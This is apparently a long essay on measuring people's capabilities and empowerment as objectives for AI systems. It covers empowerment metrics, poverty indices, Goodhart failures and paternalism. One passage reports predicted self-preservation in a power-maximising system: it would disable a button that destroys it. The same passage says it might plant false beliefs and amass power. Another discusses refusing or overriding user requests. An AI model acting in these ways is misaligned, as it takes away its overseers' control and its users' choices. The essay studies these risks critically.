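Before Edith gets the planner, only the first three lives are open to her. Q* contains the first two but not the third, because skipping meals puts her below the threshold. M contains the same two, since ready meals are better for her privacy and the carer is better for her dinners. The planner adds a life that dominates both. London and Heidari call this assistance, because it advances her life plans. A system can also assist people by improving Q*, above all by lifting them over a threshold.

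A smart speaker that plays music on request also adds to Q. If it does nothing for Edith's goals or basic capabilities, it is only a weak benefit, and London and Heidari think almost any AI product can offer somebody a weak benefit.

They also set two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet. It must leave the person at least one way of living above every threshold, and for each life in M, it must leave her a life that is at least as good by all her goals. Suppose Edith has no planner, and her son Carl installs a camera that reports her movements to him. The camera cuts her privacy to 1 however she lives. It meets the first condition because she can still eat properly. It breaks the second because no life now open to her matches the one with ready meals, which scored 1 for dinners and 3 for privacy.

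The kind of wrong depends on how and why Carl does it. If he puts his idea of her good above her own considered values, it is unjustified paternalism. It is coercion if he threatens to stop buying her groceries unless she agrees, and deception if he tells her the camera is a smoke alarm. If he wants to sell the recordings and gives no thought to her interests, it is exploitation. Domination is the most general of these wrongs. Carl dominates Edith if he has enough power over her information or circumstances to get her to live as he wants, whatever she values.

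London and Heidari adapt an example of justified paternalism from the philosopher Alan Goldman, in which a friend pulls you off a train you boarded by mistake. The friend knows which train you want, you don't know you are on the wrong one, there is no time to tell you, and being pulled off harms you less than the wrong journey would. All four conditions have to hold. At least the third is not met in Carl's case, because he could talk to Edith. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare, and prefer restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that Edith installs to cut off scam calls.

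This model separates several wrongs that a satisfaction score would lump together, but it is less useful against AI-shaped desire. It treats v as fixed and defines an interaction as something that alters a person's resources, characteristics or society. If a chatbot changed Greta's considered values but left her invitations and social skills as they were, it would meet both conditions. The model handles cravings better, because it distinguishes v from a person's passing preferences. London and Heidari offer the notation as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and do not intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, so an engineer who needs a score will have to use another method.

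### Why counting options fails

The simplest score would be the number of options in Q. In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that anyone who accepts three modest-looking axioms must rank sets of options this way:

1. Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

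Take four jobs, a, b, c and d. By the first axiom, {a} ties with {c}, so by the third, {a, b} ties with {c, b}. In the same way, {b} ties with {d}, so {c, b} ties with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and every pair of jobs offers the same amount of freedom. The second axiom puts every pair above every single job. Repeating the argument for larger sets shows that only the number of options matters.

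Sen replied that we can't judge how much freedom a set of options offers without considering how people value those options. If we only counted them, Jayamma would have more freedom with a choice of three kilns that underpay her than with one job at a fair wage. The three kilns may give her more choice in one sense, but a system that maximised choice in that sense would serve her badly.

Counting options also ignores how similar they are. It scores a blue taxi and a red taxi the same as a bus and a red taxi, although the two taxis differ only in colour and give a traveller one way to get home instead of two.

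### Empowerment

In machine learning, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can influence which future states come about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, using an idea from information theory. A channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the most information it can carry. Here the person's actions (A) are the signal sent, and the later state of the world (S) is the signal received:

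empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair can reach any of eight rooms in his building, and always gets to the one he heads for. If he is equally likely to choose each room, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about where he will be, because log₂ 8 = 3. Knowing which room he headed for removes all of that uncertainty, so his empowerment is 3 bits. If the lift breaks and he can no longer reach four of the rooms, his empowerment falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

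In a predictable world like this one, empowerment depends only on the number of distinct outcomes a person can bring about, so Sen's objection applies to it too. The man would have 2 bits of empowerment whether the four remaining rooms included his kitchen and the front door or were all store cupboards.

Empowerment does improve on counting when actions are unreliable. Suppose the lift works, but its control panel mixes up the rooms in pairs, so when the man chooses a room, he arrives at random in either that room or its pair. He might still end up in any of the eight rooms, but his choice leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which one. His empowerment is therefore 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the same as if he could choose reliably among four rooms.

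### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant usually has to work out what a person wants before it can help, and it may guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the assistant increase the person's empowerment instead. The method adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses, to the rest of the assistant's reward. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. It opens two and leaves the others shut because one is too small for the person and the other leads somewhere they can already go.

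The researchers tested this in a small grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square the person was trying to reach. The table gives results over 100 trials for a person who started in the centre with a block on every side.

| What the assistant did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
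| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, it was often because the assistant had put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them moved again. The empowerment method avoided this but took more steps, so goal inference is better when the list of possible goals is short and includes the right one. Du and colleagues also had real people land a simulated spacecraft, and found that a proxy for empowerment that takes less computation, based on how varied the final states were, helped them succeed more often.

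Empowerment is hard to compute exactly outside small grids. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues approximated it with neural networks that learn how strongly a person's actions are connected to later states. Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their coding assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. A similar writing assistant might fill in the standard opening of Ivo's housing report and leave the argument to him. That would keep him in charge of the report, but he may need to practise writing the predictable parts.

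### Useless influence

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows with an example that a large influence on the world can be worthless. A person has four possible goals and three turns. With one interface, she can flip one of seven useless switches each turn, or none, but can't reach any of her goals. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the other interface, the switches are frozen, but she can reach any one of her goals on the first, second or third turn, or do nothing. This allows 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment will give her the first interface because it has more bits.

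Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the paper's text and derivations, but this example is easy to check by hand. A companion app that let Greta choose among thousands of outfits for her chatbot could score well for the same reason.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment with a measure of whether people can attain their goals, in 1,000 randomly generated environments. Every outcome was somebody's possible goal, so there was no useless influence to distort either measure. Even so, the two measures ranked a pair of situations the same way only about 79% of the time, judging by the reported rank correlation of 0.58.

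### Power to attain goals

The second measure comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, who took their inspiration from Sen. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with some discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum is over all of a person's possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who is certain to attain any of eight goals she chooses has 3 bits of power. If she has only an even chance of attaining each, the sum with ζ = 2 is 8 × 0.5² = 2, so she has 1 bit.

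The words "if she pursued it" matter for AI-shaped desire because they make Greta's power independent of what she currently wants. Suppose she has two possible goals, human friends and chatbot company, and can always have the second. On night shifts she would have a 30% chance of making friends if she tried, which gives her log₂ (0.09 + 1) = 0.12 bits of power. Day shifts would raise the chance to 80% and her power to 0.71 bits. Talking her out of wanting friends would leave her power at 0.12 bits, so a system that maximises her power would gain nothing by doing so, while one that maximises her satisfaction score would. But the system needs a model of what Greta would do if she wanted friends, and nobody has seen her try to make any for months.

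The measure also allows for human error. People with many options are more likely to pick the wrong one, and Heitzig and Potham show that the best number to offer is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is the Boltzmann parameter for how reliably a person picks the better option. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. A person choosing among six options would pick the right one 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits of power, compared with 28% and 0.65 bits among twenty. A system that maximised empowerment would still offer all twenty. Heitzig and Potham also calculate that if people give mistaken commands 10% of the time, a patient person's system should ask for confirmation once before it acts.

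They derived these results mathematically, and the experimental evidence is slight. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a simulated robot in a grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

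Some of the predicted behaviour is worrying. The system would probably let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power than it gave, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the system would produce them only when they increased human power by its own measure. This is not very reassuring, because they also expect the measure to miss important aspects of power. They therefore have the system favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one.

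### Which goals count

Heitzig and Potham avoid a list of capabilities because it would be difficult to compile and the system would have to understand what the items mean to apply it. Instead, they require every situation that could arise to belong to at least one possible goal, and they count all goals equally. Sen's objection therefore applies again. If each of the three underpaid jobs is a goal, Jayamma has more power with those three than with the one fair job.

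Designers could give some goals more weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system might learn the weights by forming beliefs about what people actually want. But the weight on friendship would then fall as Greta lost interest in it, and the system could again gain by changing her. If designers take the weights from a list like Nussbaum's, they avoid this problem but have to defend the list. Ruan gives no formula for value, so that formal work comes after such choices and does not conceal them.

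### Whether people understand their options

If a remote control is rewired so that each button does another button's job, every button still has a distinct effect, so empowerment is unchanged, but anyone who trusts the labels gets the wrong result every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for how much a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. In their example, swapping two outcomes cuts the person's success rate from 90% to zero, while the information about their goal stays at 0.9 bits.

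The measure based on attaining goals does register the difference if the system knows what people believe about the buttons, but it might not know. Edith may be unable to complete a form that her bank considers simple, and a system that overestimates her abilities would still count the bank's services among her options. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of this kind. Asking Edith to use the form would be a better test than consulting the model.

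### Effects on other people

A system that empowers one person may disempower someone else in the process. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of generated environments.

Suppose furniture blocks a corridor in the wheelchair user's building, so that he and his neighbour can each reach four rooms. A robot that works for him moves the furniture. He can now reach eight rooms, but his neighbour only two. His empowerment has risen from 2 bits to 3, and hers has fallen from 2 to 1. This is a success under the robot's objective, and even an objective that added both scores would register no loss, because the total is still 4 bits.

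Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that penalises inequality:

combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

This sum is over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, and each room as a possible goal, moving the furniture lowers combined power from 1 bit to 0.68, so the robot would have a reason to look for another place for it. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing everything, but with three people, large enough gains for two can outweigh the third person's loss. Raising ξ to 2 would protect a person's last bit against gains to as many as three others.

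The formula protects only the people whom designers include in it. A company that sells Edith an assistant has her data and her subscription, but knows little about her neighbors. The company would also have to model what they could do, or its system would give their losses no weight.

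## Measuring capabilities when a system optimises the measure

Any score for what people could do needs evidence about things they have not done. Greta's phone may show that she saw no friends last month, but it can't show whether anyone would have come if she had asked. Most data likewise record functionings, and researchers have usually had to treat those as stand-ins for capabilities. For example, they take whether someone has been assaulted as a sign of whether she is able to stay safe. Once a system optimises a stand-in, the stand-in tends to stop tracking the capability it stood for. This tendency is called Goodhart pressure, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the problem in monetary policy.

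### Asking people what they can do

The obvious alternative is to ask people about their capabilities. Health economists developed one such questionnaire, ICECAP-A, from interviews with British adults. It covers five capabilities, and people choose one of four answers for each. For attachment, the answers run from being able to have "a lot of love, friendship and support" down to being unable to have any.

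To turn the answers into a score, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues showed 413 people descriptions of imaginary lives and asked them to pick the best and worst thing about each (*Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, 2013). They calculated the values below from these choices. A person's score is the sum of five values, one from each row, and runs from 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability).

| Capability | Full | Next level | Low | None |
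|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: feeling settled and secure | 0.222 | 0.192 | 0.101 | −0.001 |
| Attachment: love, friendship and support | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.024 |
| Autonomy: being independent | 0.188 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.006 |
| Achievement: achieving and progressing | 0.181 | 0.159 | 0.091 | 0.021 |
| Enjoyment: enjoyment and pleasure | 0.181 | 0.154 | 0.069 | −0.003 |

The steps near the bottom are worth more than those near the top, which favours people with very little. But adding the values lets a gain in one capability make up for a loss in another, which Nussbaum rejects. Suppose an assistant takes over Edith's money and appointments and keeps her entertained. If she drops one level on autonomy (from 0.156 to 0.084) and rises one on enjoyment (from 0.069 to 0.154), her total goes up by about 0.01.

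The values also come from people's preferences, so adaptation can affect them. Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier respondents cared less about attachment and more about stability and autonomy. They surveyed people only once, so they can't say which caused which. If loneliness changed what people valued, a company whose chatbot isolated its users could survey them for new values and find that isolation now lowered their scores less.

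To test whether ICECAP-A answers reflect freedom, Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, asked 418 British adults how often they could do the things in life they wanted to do. Their answers correlated at 0.54 with ICECAP-A scores, 0.44 with a standard health measure and 0.30 with happiness. Two further questions about freedom gave smaller differences, and only the difference between 0.54 and 0.30 was statistically significant. Of the five capabilities, attachment had the weakest links with freedom overall, which is a limitation when assessing companion chatbots.

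In *Do capability and functioning differ?*, Al‐Janabi (2017) asked 943 relatives of people who had had meningitis what they were able to do (capability) and what they actually did (functioning). The two answers were the same 86% of the time. Capability was higher in 12% of cases and, illogically, lower in 2%. People may live close to the limit of what they can do, or they may not distinguish the two questions. People with degrees reported a gap more often, which fits either explanation, because they may have more options or may read questionnaires more carefully.

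Some people misread the questions. In *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013), 34 people thought aloud while they filled in the form. Most managed well. One woman said she could have plenty of friendship but was choosy about company, so she was separating capability from functioning. But one man wondered whether "I can have" love meant that he was worthy of it, and then reported how much he had. Greta could likewise answer the attachment question by reporting either what she can have or what she has, and her answer alone wouldn't show which.

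### Counting who falls short of what

Policymakers often want to know how many people lack enough of several things at once. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method for this, which they set out in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011). It works as follows:

1. Choose indicators, such as schooling and clean water, and give each a weight.
2. Set a cut-off for each indicator. Anyone below it is deprived on that indicator.
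3. Set a second cut-off for how many weighted deprivations make a person poor.
4. Find H, the share of people who are poor.
5. Find A, the average share of the indicators on which poor people are deprived.
6. Multiply the two.

The result is called the adjusted headcount ratio:

M₀ = H × A

If half of a village is poor (H = 0.5) and poor villagers are deprived on 60% of the indicators on average (A = 0.6), M₀ is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. H alone would not change if every poor person became deprived on one more indicator, so the measure multiplies it by A. The United Nations Development Programme and an Oxford research centre use this method for their global poverty index. According to UNDP's *New Global Multidimensional Poverty Index Report* (2025), the index covers 109 countries with 6.3 billion people, of whom 1.1 billion are poor.

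Alkire and Foster interpret M₀ as "a measure of unfreedom". It suits questionnaires such as ICECAP-A because it uses only whether each answer is below a cut-off, so the steps between answers don't have to be equal. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how far below the cut-off anyone is.

### A system that helps the easiest cases

That omission matters when a system allocates help. Suppose a council has 200 hours of home support a week for 100 residents. It scores each resident from 0 to 100 on four capabilities: getting around, eating properly, seeing people and managing money. It counts residents as deprived overall if they score below 60 on at least two.

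Forty residents have enough of everything. Another forty score 54 on two capabilities and above 60 on the others. The remaining twenty score 30 on all four, and the council gives each of them ten hours of help a week. The council asks an AI system to reduce the number of deprived residents. The system calculates that five hours a week would raise each of the middle forty to 60, so it moves all 200 hours to them. The worst-off twenty, now without help, fall from 30 to 12 on all four capabilities.

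| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H: share of residents who are deprived | 60% | 20% |
| A: average share of capabilities they lack | 67% | 100% |
| M₀ = H × A | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| G: average shortfall, as a share of the threshold | 30% | 80% |
| M₁ = H × A × G | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The headcount falls by two thirds and M₀ by half, although twenty people have lost most of what they had. M₀ does not reflect their loss because they were already below every threshold. The rise in A does not reflect it either. A would have risen to 100% even if the worst off had stayed at 30, because the people with fewer deprivations had left the count. In that case G would also have risen, to 50%.

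M₁, which belongs to the same family of measures, does detect the harm. It rises by a third in the example, but would have fallen to 0.10 if the worst off had stayed where they were. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* (Alkire, Foster and colleagues, 2015) reserves measures like M₁ for the less common data in which the distances between scores are meaningful. A council could use M₁ for travel times or money, but not for answers such as "a little" and "quite a lot".

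M₁ can also miss losses among the worst off. If they had fallen to 24 instead of 12, M₁ would have been 0.12 both before and after, because the gains of the forty would have exactly offset the losses of the twenty. Squaring each shortfall before averaging gives large ones more weight, and that version would have risen from 0.052 to 0.072. A simpler precaution is to report a separate figure for the worst-off fifth and count how many people have become worse off.

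### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four reasons optimising a measure can defeat its purpose: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a company tests 50 equally good versions of a chatbot on 100 users each, and ICECAP-A scores vary between users by a standard deviation of 0.2. Each version's average has a random error of about 0.02, and the highest-scoring version will typically score 0.045 too high. The company would announce a gain that was entirely due to chance. Retesting that version on new users would reveal the error.

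In extremal failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range stops holding outside it. The number of free evenings Greta has each week is a reasonable sign of whether she can see friends, and going back from one to five would help her. But a system that maximised her free evenings would score highest if she lost her job.

Causal failure occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. People with bus passes may get around more easily than people without them, mostly because people buy passes where there are buses. Giving a pass to everyone in a village without a bus would raise the measure without helping anyone get around.

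Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goal. If the council paid a care firm for each resident scoring above 60, the firm could coach residents on their answers or, without lying about anything, find reasons to drop the clients who were hardest to help.

### Lowering the standard people judge by

Self-reported capability also has a weakness that bus passes lack, because a system can raise it by changing what people think they ought to be able to do. ICECAP-A does not define "a lot" of friendship. If a chatbot convinced Greta that a text message every few weeks is as much as any adult can expect, she might change her answer from "a little" to "quite a lot", raising her score by 0.093 without any more evenings with friends. Satisfaction scores have the same weakness, and asking about capability was supposed to avoid it.

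Al-Janabi and colleagues looked for this in their interviews. Older people often reinterpreted "achievement" to mean health and hobbies instead of careers, but the researchers did not find that they had lowered their standards. Some people had lowered their standards when answering the health questionnaire. A 77-year-old man who had to sit down every half hour reported no problems with walking, because he was comparing himself with others his age. The better result for ICECAP-A is only mildly reassuring, since few of the 34 people interviewed were in poor health and nobody was trying to change their standards.

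The error can also go in the opposite direction. Learning what the men earn might lead Jayamma to report that she can achieve less, just as it might make her less satisfied.

More concrete questions leave less room for either effect. Al-Janabi and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether people can walk to the shops. The company could ask Greta whom she could ring tonight, and whether that person would come if she were ill. If she agreed, it could also help her invite someone and see what happened. One refusal would prove little, but the results of several invitations would be better evidence than a box she had ticked.

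### Facebook's attempt to measure meaning

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced on Facebook that he was changing his product teams' goal from finding relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research that connecting with people we care about can be good for wellbeing, while passively reading or watching may not be. He also expected people to spend less time on the site, so the company was at least willing to say it would give up some engagement for its users' good.

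Engineers then had to decide what counted as meaningful. The points they used appear in internal documents that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the Wall Street Journal in 2021. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. The system adjusted the points for how close the people involved were, and ranked posts partly by the points it expected them to earn.

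Long comments from friends were probably a fair sign of meaningful contact before anyone optimised for them, but people also write long comments when they are furious. Facebook's researchers warned in the internal documents that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also reported that European political parties had changed what they posted, with one Polish party's staff estimating that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. This is adversarial failure, since the parties wanted attention and had learned which posts the ranking promoted.

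The measure then became hard to abandon. In 2020, staff proposed reducing the weight on predicted reshares. According to an internal summary of a meeting with Zuckerberg, he would not launch the change widely if it materially lowered the score for meaningful social interactions. Facebook did make the change for posts on politics and health.

The documents establish what happened to posts and publishers. They are much weaker evidence about whether people became lonelier or lost friends, because the points never measured that. The company could have asked randomly chosen groups of users whether they had someone to turn to, compared the groups' answers, and kept those answers out of the ranking.

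### Scoring models on flourishing

Most tests of language models check for failures such as false or toxic answers, as Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Positive Alignment*. A few recent tests are designed to measure whether a model benefits people.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions across seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers, and other language models grade the responses to the rest. Of the 28 models in the first round, the best scored 72 out of 100, and faith was among the weakest areas. The researchers work with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. A secular critic might leave faith off the list or doubt that a low score there is a fault.

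The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product. A model with six scores of 90 and one of 30 would have an ordinary average of 81 but a geometric mean of 77. This discourages neglect of any one area without ruling it out.

*HumaneBench*, which the group Building Humane Technology released in 2025, tests how easily instructions can make a model stop behaving well. It runs the same scenarios with ordinary instructions, with instructions to put people's wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it. Most of the models tested became actively harmful when told to disregard wellbeing. A developer who quotes only the score under ordinary instructions therefore tells readers little about how the model will behave in a product whose operator has given it different instructions.

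Both benchmarks grade answers. A chatbot could score well on relationships by giving Greta excellent advice about friendship every night for eight months, even if she stayed home to read it instead of going out.

### How far safeguards help

A company can keep some indicators out of training, so that the system gets no reward for raising them. Anderson and colleagues instead want providers to follow up with consenting users days or weeks later, and eventually to train on the results where researchers have validated them. They also suggest training a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, because the results arrive slowly. That prediction would be a proxy for a questionnaire, which is already a proxy for a person's life. Training on outcomes is still better than training on approval, but the company then needs other indicators to check the result, and it has to keep those out of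 both training and product decisions. If managers use one of them to choose among 50 versions, they are optimising it themselves, and part of the winner's score will again be due to luck.

Testing people without the system is the best check on skills. A chatbot can persuade Ivo that he writes well, but it can't persuade a reader who marks a report he wrote alone. The test is less suitable where the system is a legitimate part of the capability. Taking away a man's wheelchair would be the wrong way to assess how well he gets around, and Edith's meal planner may be more like the wheelchair than like the chatbot's help with Ivo's drafts. The test also does little to correct for lowered standards, since Greta would still have hers during a fortnight without the chatbot.

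Independent auditors are the main protection against adversarial failure. They should choose whom to interview, and should include people who have stopped using the product, since the company has the least reason to look for them. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers disclose what each mode of a product is optimised for, so that auditors can compare its behaviour with its purpose, and that the same evaluations be rerun after each major update. In the council's case, an auditor who visited five of the worst-off twenty would have learned more than she could have from M₀.

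A company can prevent trade-offs between capabilities by reporting each one separately and refusing to release a version that lowers any of them. This would have protected Edith's autonomy, but it also produces false alarms. If a company tests five unrelated capabilities at the usual 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has. A second trial of the doubtful capability would settle most such cases but would cause a delay. Separate reporting would not have protected the worst-off residents either, because the headcount improved on two capabilities and got worse on none.

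Finally, designers can limit how hard a system optimises. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise, though mainly because people should direct their own lives. A limit also helps with measurement, since extremal failures become more likely the harder a system optimises. Choosing the best of five versions instead of 50 would cut the expected luck in the winner's score from 0.045 to 0.023, but would also miss some versions that really were better. Even a weak optimiser can do serious harm if the measure is wrong, as in the council's case, where the system only had to compare two ways of spending 200 hours.

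## Protecting options without deciding how people live

Suppose Greta moves to day shifts, sleeps well, and still turns down every invitation in favour of the chatbot. She can have friends but doesn't want them. If the company cares about her capabilities, it has to decide how hard it may try to change her mind.

### Nussbaum's rule and her exceptions

Nussbaum argues that governments should secure capabilities and leave functionings to each person's choice. In her words, societies should promote opportunities that people "may or may not exercise in action". She presents the approach as treating each person as an end and respecting their power to define themselves.

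She intends this to answer the charge of paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. An official who follows the rule can leave a hermit alone as long as he could have friends if he wanted them. Likewise, the company should make sure that Greta really can have friends, and then let her stay in if she prefers.

Nussbaum thinks governments should sometimes do more than protect people's options. She supports compulsory schooling because it protects the choices children will have as adults. She also thinks governments should treat people with dignity, rather than merely give them the option of it. She objects to an imagined state that gives each citizen a penny, then respects those who give it back and humiliates those who keep it. For the same reason, a benefits office should not let claimants agree to insults from its AI system in return for a faster decision.

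### Whether the rule avoids paternalism

One objection is that listing capabilities favours some lives over others. *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* (Deneulin, 2002) argues that policies based on capabilities cannot avoid promoting one conception of the human good. A company that spends money on keeping friendship possible, but not solitude, has taken a position on how people should live, even if it never criticises those who prefer to be alone. A capability theorist could soften this by protecting people's control over each part of life, including the ability to keep others away, but somebody would still have to decide which parts matter enough to protect.

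Carter (2014) argues in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* that capability theorists emphasise capabilities when they want to avoid paternalism, but are drawn back towards functionings because they also want to avoid fetishism. Fetishism here means valuing opportunities for their own sake when what matters is the lives people lead with them. Carter finds that these theorists seem to move between three accounts of how capabilities and functionings are related, each with a different degree of paternalism. He argues that only a fourth account, which recognises that freedom has value regardless of what it is freedom to do, would remove the paternalism entirely.

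If AI designers rely on the fourth account alone, they have no reason to protect Greta's chance of friendship more than her chance to choose among a thousand outfits for her chatbot. Counting options and measuring empowerment have a similar problem. A designer who wants to treat friendship as more important than outfits therefore has to accept a little paternalism.

The exceptions may also expand until little is left of the rule. Claassen's *Capability Paternalism* (2014) uses Nussbaum's statements to identify five categories in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings, and warns that some of them could expand. This could happen with Greta in at least two ways.

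First, some capabilities survive only if people use them. If Greta refuses every invitation for two years, people will stop inviting her, and she may get worse at talking to strangers. Somebody who wanted to preserve her capability would have a reason to get her to a party now and then.

Second, some choices take away capabilities a person would otherwise have later. Greta, for example, could tell her old friends never to contact her again. But people also close off options when they have children, enter a convent or emigrate, and a system that resisted every such choice would be intolerable.

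Claassen says the limits of this expansion depend on how high the thresholds are, how long the list is, and how far people are responsible for losses they choose. If the threshold for friendship is having one person who would come if you were ill, Greta can refuse many parties before she falls below it. If it is five close friends, the company will have a reason to interfere much sooner. Claassen later proposed a theory with one central capability, which he calls navigational agency, roughly the ability to choose for oneself among the ways of life a society offers. According to Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism*, he wanted to stop the list from growing, since once theorists start naming capabilities it is hard to explain why skiing should not be one.

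Nussbaum's rule therefore reduces paternalism without eliminating it. A company that adopts it still has to decide which kinds of interference are acceptable, and on what evidence.

### From informing to overriding

The table ranks six things an AI system could do when it doubts that a request is good for the person who made it, from least to most interference.

| Action | Evidence that would justify it | Consent | How it goes wrong |
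|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inform | A true and relevant fact that she may not know | Her request for help is enough | The system picks facts that all point one way |
| 2. Offer an alternative | Another option may serve an aim she has stated | None, if she also gets what she asked for | The system puts more effort into the option it favours |
| 3. Ask a question | Her answer could change what would help | None for one question, but agreement for a series | The question is leading, or she learns which answer gets her past it |
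| 4. Add a delay | The step is hard to undo, and she seems upset, exhausted or under pressure | She chose the delay in advance, or can skip it | Waiting costs her something the system doesn't know about |
| 5. Decline to assist | Strong evidence of serious harm | None, but the system must admit that it is refusing | It does the job badly on purpose, or she has no other way to get it done |
| 6. Act against the request | Near certainty of grave harm, and no time to ask | Advance agreement, except in an emergency | A mistake may be irreversible, and she may never find out |

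Whether a delay or a refusal restricts people more depends on the circumstances. If an assistant refuses to write a letter, most people can write it themselves at once, whereas a delay they can't skip could make them miss a deadline. But if Edith can reach her bank only through an assistant, its refusal amounts to a ban.

A simple calculation shows why the stronger actions need better evidence. Let p be the probability that the request would harm the person in a way she would want to avoid, L the size of that harm, and C the cost of interfering with her if the request was fine. If interfering always prevents the harm, the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost when:

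p > C / (C + L)

Suppose a request has probability p of leading to 10 units of harm. If an unnecessary question does 0.2 units of harm by annoying the person, asking is worthwhile when p is above 2%. A day's delay that does 1 unit of harm when unnecessary requires p above 9%, a refusal that does 5 requires 33%, and acting against the request, which does 40, requires 80%. These figures are invented, and the thresholds would be higher for actions that often fail to prevent the harm.

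In the earlier classifier example, about 27% of the people flagged as having an adaptive preference really had one. If we use that as p, a flag would justify a question or a delay but not a refusal. Among people whose diagnosis an interviewer then confirmed, the figure was about 87%, which is high enough for the system to act against the request. But suppose Greta has talked to an interviewer, understood the concern, and still wants to drop her friends. It would be outrageous for the system to write to them secretly and ask them to keep trying. The formula treats overriding an adult who has heard the objections and said no as just another harm to be weighed, so it can rule out an action but can't authorise one.

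Even mild actions can steer people. A nudge, such as making one option the default, influences people while leaving all their options open. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, fears that nudging by AI systems would undermine autonomy on a large scale, and proposes that they ask questions and help people inquire for themselves, as Socrates did. This is a good reason to prefer questions when the system doesn't know what would help. But questions can steer people too, as "Won't your friends be hurt?" pushes Greta towards one answer. Koralus also recognises that modern life already gives people more questions than they can handle, so an assistant that examined every request would leave them worse at getting things done.

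### One request from an adult and from a child

Suppose Greta asks a general assistant to write a message telling three old friends to stop inviting her out. The assistant should write it. It can add a second version, equally well written, that says she wants a quiet few months and will get in touch in the spring. It can also ask whether she wants the break to be permanent, if she hasn't made that clear. If she says yes, it should give her the message she asked for.

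The assistant has no good reason to refuse to write Greta's message. It is lawful and isn't cruel, she could write it herself in two minutes, and she may know things about these friends that she hasn't mentioned. A delay would be reasonable only if there were some sign of trouble, such as a furious argument an hour earlier, and she should be able to skip it.

Now suppose Mina, who is twelve, asks for the same message to three friends from school. The assistant should start with the question, because the likely explanations are different. The friends may be bullying her, or she may have argued with them that afternoon. An adult she met online may have told her to cut them off.

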